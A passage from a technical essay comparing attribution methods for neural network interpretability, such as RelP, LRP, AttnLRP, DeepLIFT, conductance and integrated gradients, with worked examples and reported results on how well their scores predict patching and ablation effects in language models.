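The backward pass then uses only $z^+$ and ignores negative contributions. This replacement model differs from the original in its linear parts as well as its nonlinear ones, and it has the same problems as the $z^+$ rule.

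RelP scores need not resemble the original model's gradient, even though RelP is called a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP scores for forecasting models in this way and uses their average absolute value as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. This substitution is doubtful because, in the GELU example at $z=-1$, the frozen slope is almost twice the size of the derivative and has the opposite sign. The score also depends on the size of the input.

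### Two versions under one name

The papers that use these rules don't freeze the same parts:

| Method | Normalization scale | Attention weights | Gate of GELU or SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, as Arras and colleagues apply it | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| AttnLRP | Frozen | Half rule, then gradient through the softmax | Frozen |
| RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Frozen | Ordinary gradient | Frozen |
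| RelP, Arora and colleagues | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the half rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, since the GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated layers. They list the AH-rule but did not use it in their experiments, so their published results are for a version of RelP in which scores can flow through attention weights. Arora and colleagues block that route, so a result for RelP from one paper may not carry over to the other.

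The choice of backward method can greatly affect which units are selected. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the neurons that RelP and a version of integrated gradients selected for the same tasks. Only about 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both.

### Activation differences and completeness

The usual argument for these rules is that they restore completeness. The proofs multiply the coefficient by the activation itself, while RelP multiplies it by the difference between two activations, so completeness may not hold for RelP.

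It does not in general. In the product example, let $p=2$ and $q=3$ on the original input and $p=q=1$ on the other. The output then falls from 6 to 1, a change of −5.

| Method | Estimate for $p$ | Estimate for $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| RelP with the half rule | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| RelP with $q$ frozen | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT's 2016 product rule | −2 | −3 | −5 |

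Only DeepLIFT's rule gives the right total, because its multipliers use the activations from both inputs. The half rule is complete here only if both activations are 0 on the other input.

Frozen gates have the same problem. If a patch moves the input of a GELU from −1 to 2, its output rises by 2.11. The frozen slope predicts a rise of $3\times0.159=0.48$, which is closer than the fall of 0.25 predicted by the ordinary gradient but still far too small.

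More generally, suppose that freezing makes everything after the scored layer linear, so that the replacement model's output is $\sum_n n\,\rho_n$ plus a constant. Summing RelP's estimates over the layer gives

$$\sum_n\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\rho_n=\tilde F(x')-F(x),$$

where $\tilde F(x')$ is what the replacement model built for $x$ would output if it received the layer's activations from $x'$. The original model would recompute its attention weights, scales and gates for $x'$. The sum therefore equals the real change, $F(x')-F(x)$, if those parts have the same values on both inputs, and otherwise only by coincidence.

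Arora and colleagues prove completeness for activation times gradient. The proof applies to their single-prompt experiments, which use a zero baseline, but not to their experiments with pairs of prompts. Even with a zero baseline, biases account for part of the total, and the scores of the neurons in one MLP layer do not add up to the total because the residual stream bypasses them.

RelP's estimates for single units may still be good. In nearly all of the comparisons by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, these estimates matched measured patching effects better than attribution patching did. But completeness can't explain this result, because the experiments used activation differences and left attention unfrozen.

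### What frozen attention hides

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. Freezing the attention weights treats them as constants, so the backward pass reaches only the values. If every path from a unit to the output passes through a query or a key, every term in the unit's coefficient contains the derivative of a frozen weight, which is zero. The unit therefore scores exactly 0, however much the output depends on it.

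For example, in the earlier prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", one unit might detect that "John" has occurred twice, and a later head might use this to attend to "Mary" and copy the name. Ablating the unit could change the answer to "John". With frozen attention, however, the units that supplied the name "Mary" get all the credit, and the unit that caused the head to attend to it gets none.

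We can compare the rules on a small example. A token attends to two others with attention logits (the raw scores before the softmax) of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.881 and 0.119. The two tokens have values of 1 and 0, respectively, so the head outputs 0.881.

| | First value | First attention logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when set to 0 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 1.262 |
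| Gradient times activation | 0.881 | 0.210 | 1.091 |
| Attention frozen | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |
| AttnLRP | 0.440 | 0.105 | 0.545 |

Freezing attention gives complete scores and the exact effect of removing the value, but it assigns no score to whatever set the logit. The ordinary gradient gives the logit a score, but that score is too low. The version of RelP with unfrozen attention uses the ordinary gradient for the head, so its scores aren't complete even for a zero baseline.

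The gradient's advantage all but disappears when attention is saturated, as in the earlier sigmoid example, where it predicted hardly any of the change.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and other researchers introduced in 2024, passes scores through the softmax. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method first applies the half rule to each product of an attention weight and a value. The weights now have scores of their own, $R_{A_k}$. To pass them on to the attention logits $\ell_i$, AttnLRP uses gradient times activation for the softmax, which comes to

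$$R_{\ell_i}=\ell_i\Big(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

In the example, the output of 0.881 splits into 0.440 for the value and 0.440 for the weight. The first logit then gets $2\times(0.440-0.881\times0.440)=0.105$. Each logit is a product of a query and a key, so the half rule applies again and the query and key each get about 0.05.

The scores sum to 0.545, so 0.335 is lost in the softmax. Arras and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax returns positive weights even if all its inputs are 0, much as a layer with a bias returns a nonzero output for an input of zero. With both logits at 0, the head in the example would still output 0.5. The comparison is reasonable, but it means AttnLRP, like the 0-rule with biases, doesn't pass on the whole output.

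AttnLRP gives the first value only half of its ablation effect because it assigns the other half to the attention weight. Frozen attention may therefore be better for finding the units that supplied the copied information, but finding the units that direct attention requires AttnLRP or the ordinary gradient.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP layers. The transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates these layers with features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The paper uses this model to build attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, the researchers also freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators for that prompt, which makes all interactions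 between features linear.

The main advantage of freezing here is linearity. If nothing nonlinear lies between two features, the first feature's effect on the second is the first's activation times a constant, and the contributions to a feature add up exactly.

Arora and colleagues do something similar with the model's own neurons. To find the direct effect of one neuron on another, they freeze attention and block the gradient at every MLP layer in between. Without this block, they get the total effect, which includes routes through other neurons. They express each connection as a share of the output. If a neuron contributes 1 to another neuron's activation of 4, and that second neuron has a score of 2, the connection's share is $\tfrac14\times2=0.5$.

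Because attention is frozen, these graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Knowledge Atlas, another summary of Anthropic's work, also lists this limitation. The graph can look complete because its contributions add up, even though it omits the decisive step of the computation.

One way to fill the gap is to explain the attention logits separately. With a frozen normalization scale, the query and the key are both sums of contributions from earlier units, apart from biases, so their product is a sum over pairs. Take a head with one-dimensional queries and keys. Units A and B contribute 2 and 1 to the query, and units C and D contribute 3 and −1 to the key:

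| | C (3) | D (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (2) | 6 | −2 |
| B (1) | 3 | −1 |

The four entries add up to $3\times2=6$, which is the logit. The half rule would reduce this table to scores of 2, 1, 4.5 and −1.5 for the four units. These have the same sum but no longer show that the match between A and C matters most. The pairs explain only the logit, however. Attention to a token depends on how its logit compares with those of the other tokens, so a full explanation has to include those too.

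### Comparing the decomposition methods

Arras and colleagues tested several of these methods on about 28,600 sentences from Wikipedia. The models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They scored each word for its contribution to the difference between the two verb forms' logits and checked where the subject ranked. A result of 1 means the subject always came first, and a subject in second place counts as ½.

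The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, which also freezes attention weights and normalization scales. It does not pass scores back through MLP layers, so it can score whole layers and attention heads but not neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B | BERT base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.623 | not tested |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.706 | 0.533 | 0.637 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.814 | 0.705 |
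| Gradient times input | 0.353 | 0.407 | 0.316 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.551 | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| Random scores | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.149 |

Gradient times input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 Small and only a little better on Llama, so changing the backward pass clearly helps. The best change depends on the model. Freezing attention was better for GPT-2, and passing scores through the softmax was better for Llama and BERT. Arras and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger models they tested from each family, but could not explain the difference, since the architectures share most of their components.

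The test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb form relied mainly on the subject. This assumption is plausible for these sentences, but nobody checked it by changing the words. The scores are only for words, so two methods could agree on the subject while assigning importance to quite different hidden units.

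## How well the scores predict interventions

The most direct way to check a hidden unit's score is to change the unit and see what happens to the output. But the outcome depends on how many units the researcher changes at once. Here are three methods' scores for the small network at $x=2$, with a baseline of $x=0$, next to the actual effects of ablation:

| Units set to 0 | Actual drop | Gradient times activation | DeepLIFT, Rescale | Conductance |
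|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient times activation predicts both single ablations exactly, but not the joint one. DeepLIFT and conductance predict the joint ablation correctly, as any complete method must, but overestimate the effect of removing $h_1$ alone. The choice between single and joint ablations can therefore favour one kind of method over another.

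### Removing one filter at a time

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on Inception, an image classifier. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and ablated them one by one, setting each filter's bias to $-\infty$ so that its ReLU never switched on. They then correlated the scores with the drop in the logit of the predicted label, and repeated the process for the other methods. They ran a similar test on 100 sentences with a network that classified reviews as positive or negative:

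| Score | Correlation, Inception | Correlation, review network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

They warn that this test artificially favours gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient over a larger step. I only partly agree. The success of gradient times activation is a real result if we want to know what happens when a single filter is removed. It is misleading only if the score is supposed to measure a filter's share of a joint effect, as conductance does. The 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because the review network has only one layer of ten neurons between the pooled filters and the logit, which leaves little room for nonlinearity.

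The test is more informative about the other two scores, activation and internal influence. Activation hardly predicts the effects of interventions. Internal influence has the wrong sign on average in the review network. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the scaling terms that internal influence omits. One of these terms, the word embedding, has mostly negative values in that network.

A test on ten high-scoring filters can't reveal an important filter that scored low. Saturation causes gradient times activation to give important filters low scores, so the test may overstate how well this method predicts interventions.

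Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to remove before Inception changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 out of 5,484, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not report a count for gradient times activation, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

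Their other experiment asked whether high-scoring filters can identify a class. They chose four sets of five labels, two with similar labels (such as types of boat) and two with random ones. For each method, they selected the filters with the highest total scores on about 30 training images per label, trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone, and tested it on about 20 other images per label. These are the accuracies over all four sets, in percent:

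| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

Conductance leads throughout, except for types of boat with 15 filters, where internal influence leads by about one image. Its advantage over gradient times activation shrinks from 12 points to about 3 as the number of filters grows. However, the experiment involves no intervention on the original network, and a filter may distinguish meerkats from toasters very well even if the network makes little use of it. The result supports using conductance to find filters typical of a class, but it doesn't overturn the ablation result.

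### Removing a tenth of a layer

Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of units in a handwritten-digit classifier. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image and set them all to their all-black values at once. The output was the logit of the top class minus the mean logit over all classes. The error was the absolute difference between the actual change in this output and the change predicted by summing the units' scores.

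| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564.1 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,082.6 |

Even with ten integration steps, conductance took about 37 times as long as default DeepLIFT, although Shrikumar and colleagues say better batching would speed it up. Using 100 steps didn't reduce conductance's error, so coarse integration doesn't explain it.

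Three of the methods are almost tied. Their scores are identical in a ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero, so they should nearly agree here if the biases had little effect. But the tie doesn't prove this explanation, since quite different scores can have the same average error. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that the gradient may do worse elsewhere because of saturation. They scored logits instead of probabilities to avoid saturation in the softmax, which removed one situation where gradients do badly.

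The default version of DeepLIFT uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, and its error is 43% lower than that of the other methods in the second layer but only about 8% lower in the first. One possible reason is how the test selects units. In the earlier example $\min(a,b)$ with $a=3$ and $b=1$, Rescale gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 1, while RevealCancel gives each ½. The test would pick $a$ because it is further from its reference. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 1, so Rescale is wrong by 1 and RevealCancel by only ½. If the test picked $b$ instead, Rescale would be right.

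The size of the group also matters, and a fraction other than a tenth of a layer might well have produced a different ranking. Every complete method has zero error by construction for a whole layer, while the gradient has the advantage described above for a single unit.

### Patching whole components in language models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both attribution patching and RelP with actual activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts of the John-and-Mary kind, in which the second prompt swaps the two names, and measured the difference between the logits of the names. The table shows how strongly the estimates correlated with the measured effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

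| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
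| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

RelP does better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching already did well on attention outputs in most of the models, though notably not in GPT-2 Large, so there was less room for improvement.

In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differs from attribution patching only in freezing LayerNorm's scale and the gates of the GELUs, so one or both of these changes must explain the improvement. Kramár and colleagues had expected a frozen scale to help with whole residual streams. These results fit that expectation, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made both changes together, so the results don't isolate the effect of freezing the scale.

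The experiment summed the estimates over all the coordinates of each vector, so each score covers the whole output of an attention or MLP layer, or the whole residual stream, rather than a single neuron. Linear estimates are least accurate for large patches like these, as we saw with LayerNorm. RelP's advantage could be smaller for single neurons, because patching them changes the residual stream much less.

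Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that are all ten times too small still have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. A few extreme values can also dominate it. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is very inaccurate on the first MLP layer and RelP largely corrects this, so part of the increase in correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 may come from that one layer.

I find the result for Qwen2-7B more worrying, because RelP's best correlation there is 0.622, though it still beats attribution patching. In all three model families with several sizes, RelP's correlations for the residual stream and MLP outputs are lowest in the largest model. These are too few models to establish a trend, and 7 billion parameters is small for a current language model.

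### Keeping a few units and removing the rest

Research on circuits usually asks a different question: do the highest-scoring units reproduce the behaviour by themselves? A circuit here is a set $C$ of units. Let $m(C)$ be the chosen output when the researcher keeps these units and sets all the others to their mean activations, $m(M)$ the output of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the output when every unit is at its mean. Then

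$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

The completeness of a circuit $C$ is the faithfulness of the units outside $C$. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores, which means that the scores add up to the output. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it reproduces the behaviour and the units outside it cannot.

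The small network shows why both measures are necessary. At $x=2$, with 0 in place of the means, keeping only $h_1$ gives an output of 1, so the circuit $\{h_1\}$ has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But keeping only $h_2$ also gives an output of 1, so the completeness of $\{h_1\}$ is 1, the worst possible value. The circuit $\{h_1,h_2\}$ has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

These measures use the scores only to decide which units to keep, so a method can do well even if its scores are the wrong size, as long as it ranks the right units highest.

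Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used both measures to compare RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on Pythia-70M. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject. The researchers selected units on 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. The two methods performed about equally well when the units were sparse autoencoder features, although RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did somewhat better with neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

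### Two hundred neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues suspected that neurons looked so inefficient because earlier work had used the wrong coordinates. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a weight matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of this output vector as the neurons, so Arora and colleagues used the activations instead.

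The test used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". For each kind, the scores were averaged over 300 pairs of sentences, and the circuit made of the highest-scoring units was tested on 40 other pairs. When both were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

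Their explanation is that each neuron passes through its own nonlinearity, which makes the network more likely to use different neurons for separate purposes. Output coordinates have no such individual role. The distribution of the scores fits this explanation. Activations had more extreme scores, so a few of them could account for more of the effect. The top activations came from layers throughout the model, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

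For MLP activations, RelP improved on ten-step integrated gradients. Its circuits of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP also beat integrated gradients for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not for autoencoder features in the residual stream. The advantage for MLP activations remained when Arora and colleagues scored single sentences against a baseline of zero, and when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation.

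This result is good evidence for RelP's ranking, particularly because the circuits were tested on the original model and parts of it were frozen only to compute the scores. But the comparison used ten-step integrated gradients, so it doesn't show that RelP would beat a more accurate integral. The experiment also didn't test conductance.

The test is also unlikely to reveal that RelP misses neurons that only direct attention. The subject is always in the same position in these sentences, so a neuron that directs attention there probably has a similar activation every time, and setting it to its mean would do little harm. Prompts in which the relevant word's position varies would be a harder test.

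Arora and colleagues also changed some high-scoring neurons directly. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 high-scoring neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer. Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

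These effects are large for so few neurons. However, the researchers chose the neurons partly by their descriptions and picked the factor for each group. The experiment therefore shows that some high-scoring neurons have strong effects, but it doesn't show that the scores predict how strong those effects are.

### Scoring the connections

Arora and colleagues scored connections among the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per example. They compared scores from ten-step integrated gradients along the input path, RelP with total effects, and RelP with direct effects. They removed the weakest connections first and dropped a neuron once it had no incoming or no outgoing connections.

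Direct effects worked best, reaching more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. (The paper calls this 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of the maximum it gives.) One reason may be that total effects double count. Suppose neuron A affects C only through B. Total effects give a score to the connections from A to B and from B to C, but also to the one from A to C, which contributes nothing directly. Direct effects give the connection from A to C a score of 0.

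The evaluation appears to ablate only the neurons that drop out, not individual connections. If so, it tests whether the connection scores preserve the right neurons, but it would not distinguish between two methods that preserve the same neurons and disagree about how they are connected.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a 2025 set of tests for methods that find circuits. It uses larger units than neurons, namely attention heads and whole MLP layers. A method ranks the connections between them, and the benchmark replaces the activations carried by the excluded connections with those from an altered prompt. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections, the benchmark computes

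$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-\text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

Lower is better. A circuit that reproduced 90% of the behaviour at every size would get 0.1, and so would one that overshot to 110%. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Method | John and Mary | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
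| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, input path | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, activation path | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On the benchmark average, RelP ties with attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient. RelP is alone in first place only on the hard science questions, so the table doesn't really support Arora and colleagues' conclusion that it is the best method on the benchmark. Averaging the rounded values in each row puts attribution patching slightly ahead, with 0.080 against 0.084 for RelP, though rounding could account for the difference.

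The comparison also slightly favors RelP, because its numbers are for the best of several variants, while the other methods' numbers come from the benchmark's own paper. So there is no clear sign that RelP improves on the ordinary gradient at this level of detail, despite its much better correlations for MLP outputs in the patching experiment. On the first two tasks, nearly every method in the table scores close to 0, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

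### Tests of attribution patching in 2026

The ordinary gradient predicts the results of patching much better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two methods was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change that had a negative effect when measured.

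Zhang and Wang measured the error in 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest patching effects, they took the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Unlike correlation, this measure counts estimates of the wrong size as errors. It also includes important components that a method scored too low, which the test on Inception could not do.

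They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component and correct it with the next term of the Taylor expansion. If the patch changes the activation by $\delta$, the estimate becomes

$$g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Take an output of $a^2$ and a patch that moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true change is 8, the gradient predicts $2\times2=4$, and the second term adds the missing 4. Computing this term takes one extra backward pass. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one.

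Here are four of their results, with errors in percent. GIM is another method that modifies the gradient in the backward pass:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
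| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |

In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who patched only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. For MLP neurons, the correction reduced the error by 56–67% when Zhang and Wang scored them before the nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% when they scored them after it. This suggests that much of the curvature when scoring before the nonlinearity comes from the nonlinearity itself, and supports scoring neurons after it.

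Zhang and Wang computed integrated gradients separately for each head, so they estimate that the method takes about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama 3.1 8B. This version should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, according to the earlier proof. In Gemma, however, its error levels off at about 41%, almost the same as the error of the five-step correction. Since two different approximations agree so closely, more steps probably wouldn't remove the remaining error, and something other than curvature may cause it.

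The comparison left out RelP because RelP scores units at a different level of detail. GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Its developers designed it to find good circuits of connections, not to estimate the effect of each component, so this result doesn't mean that GIM fails at its intended purpose. We also can't infer from it how RelP would have done. But it shows that altering the gradient can improve one kind of result and make another much worse.

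### RelP and integrated gradients on six tasks

Li and Subramani used RelP and the input-path version of integrated gradients on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they selected the top 10% of neurons on each of 1,000 examples, then kept the neurons selected on at least half of the examples. They set these neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

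To check that the neurons mattered for this task in particular, the paper compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the neurons chosen for the other five tasks. The difference was 29.4 percentage points for integrated gradients and 26.8 for RelP, so RelP did slightly worse for neurons. RelP did better for whole attention heads and MLP layers, with 5.4 points against 0.7 for integrated gradients, but neither method found components that were very specific to a task.

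The John-and-Mary task was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed the neurons chosen for it, accuracy on the task didn't change. RelP's high correlations in the patching experiment came from the same kind of prompt, but they were for the outputs of whole layers, so success with layers evidently doesn't guarantee a useful set of neurons.

The selected neurons also varied greatly between examples. With either method, neurons that appeared in at least half of the selections made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons may have worked partly because their sentences all follow the same few patterns.

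The two methods' scores for components on the same example had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method altered the selected components more than changing the task did. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Agreement may be better at the top of a ranking, as *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found for neurons in Pythia-1B. But in Li and Subramani's experiment, RelP and integrated gradients chose mostly different neurons, and removing either set did similar damage.

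## Whether choosing a rule settles which units matter

In the small network at $x=2$, with a baseline of $x=0$, the main methods give the two hidden units these scores:

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | Each unit's activation times the output's response to a tiny change in it |
| LRP, 0-rule | 0 | 0 | Each unit's share of the output value, after the biases have taken theirs |
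| Ablation of one unit | 0 | 0 | The drop in the output when only that unit returns to its baseline |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | ⅔ | ⅓ | Each unit's part in the rise if both activations grow steadily and together |
| Conductance | 1 | 0 | The part of the rise that passes through each unit as the input grows from 0 to 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | The average rise when that unit switches on, over both possible orders |

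All six rows are correct, and all six describe the same function, $F=\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$. To find the Shapley values, start with both units at 0 and switch them to their actual activations one at a time:

| Order | Rise when $h_1$ switches | Rise when $h_2$ switches |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ first | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

With only two units, a unit's Shapley value is the average of the effect of restoring it alone (1 here) and the effect of ablating it alone (0).

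The rows disagree because two numbers are too few to describe what these units do together. The output is 0 with both units off and 1 with either or both of them on. A third number, the interaction, would complete the description:

$$F(\text{both})-F(h_1\text{ only})-F(h_2\text{ only})+F(\text{neither})=1-1-1+0=-1.$$

It is negative because each unit makes the other redundant. Either unit can be deleted as a spare, but disabling the output requires removing both. Neither fact follows from scores of ⅔ and ⅓. For $n$ units there are $2^n$ combinations of on and off, so a list of $n$ scores leaves out more as the layer grows.

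### What a rule already assumes

One response is that choosing a rule only replaces the question of which units matter with questions about each choice built into the rule, such as which baseline is right. Earlier examples showed how these choices affect the scores. With $x=1$ as the reference, DeepLIFT gives both units 0. Different paths through the same activations give all the credit to $h_1$, all of it to $h_2$, or any division in between. Freezing attention gives a score of 0 to a unit that affects the output only by directing attention.

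Another choice is between direct and total effects. Suppose unit $a$ feeds only unit $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, the output is $F=b$, and $a=1$. Removing either unit reduces the output to 0. Both units have a total effect of 1, so adding their total effects counts the same output twice. The direct effect is 1 for $b$ but 0 for $a$, even though the output depends on $a$.

The choice of units may matter most. We can describe the layer of $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally well by their sum $p=h_1+h_2$ and their difference $q=h_1-h_2$. The output is then $\min(1,p)$, and at $x=2$ we have $p=3$ and $q=1$. With these units, DeepLIFT, conductance, ablation and Shapley values all give $p$ a score of 1 and $q$ a score of 0. Only gradient times activation and LRP still give 0 to both. So most of the disagreement in the first table was about how to divide the contribution of $p$ between $h_1$ and $h_2$, although the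 output depends only on their sum.

It doesn't follow that $p$ and $q$ are the better units. In this network $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have their own ReLU, and Arora and colleagues prefer neurons to output coordinates for that sort of reason. A sparse autoencoder makes the opposite choice and learns new directions. Li and Subramani compared the two in Gemma 2 2B. A task's circuit contained 226 autoencoder features on average, or 2,242 neurons, and removing either kind did similar damage. (The difference in size is partly built in. They took the top 10% of all neurons, but only the top 10% of the features that had a nonzero score on that example.)

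A proof that LRP's 0-rule and gradient times activation are equivalent can't settle which units matter. Someone who thinks that a saturated output still depends on $h_1$ has the same objection to both methods, and the proof gives them no reason to withdraw it. The proof is still useful because it shows that one objection, or one experiment, covers both methods.

### Whether axioms can choose

Those who favor axioms reply that some rules are better than others, and that we can write down what a reasonable score must do. One such axiom, completeness, rules out the methods in the first three rows of the table because their scores don't sum to 1. This leaves DeepLIFT, conductance and Shapley values.

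Adding the symmetry axiom doesn't separate them. It requires equal scores for two variables if swapping them never changes the function and they have the same values and the same baselines. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ never changes $\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$, but their activations are 2 and 1, so the axiom doesn't apply. Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to single out the straight line among all paths, while accepting that a Shapley method also satisfies their axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues, citing a 2021 observation by Lerma and Lucas, add that other single-path methods satisfying all the axioms are easy to construct, though none are as simple.

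A stronger axiom, proportionality, does decide the case. It requires scores proportional to the variables' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Our output depends only on $h_1+h_2$, so the scores must be in the ratio 2 to 1, and completeness then fixes them at ⅔ and ⅓. In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying a list of axioms that includes proportionality. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the proof and closed it with their axiom about negative scores.

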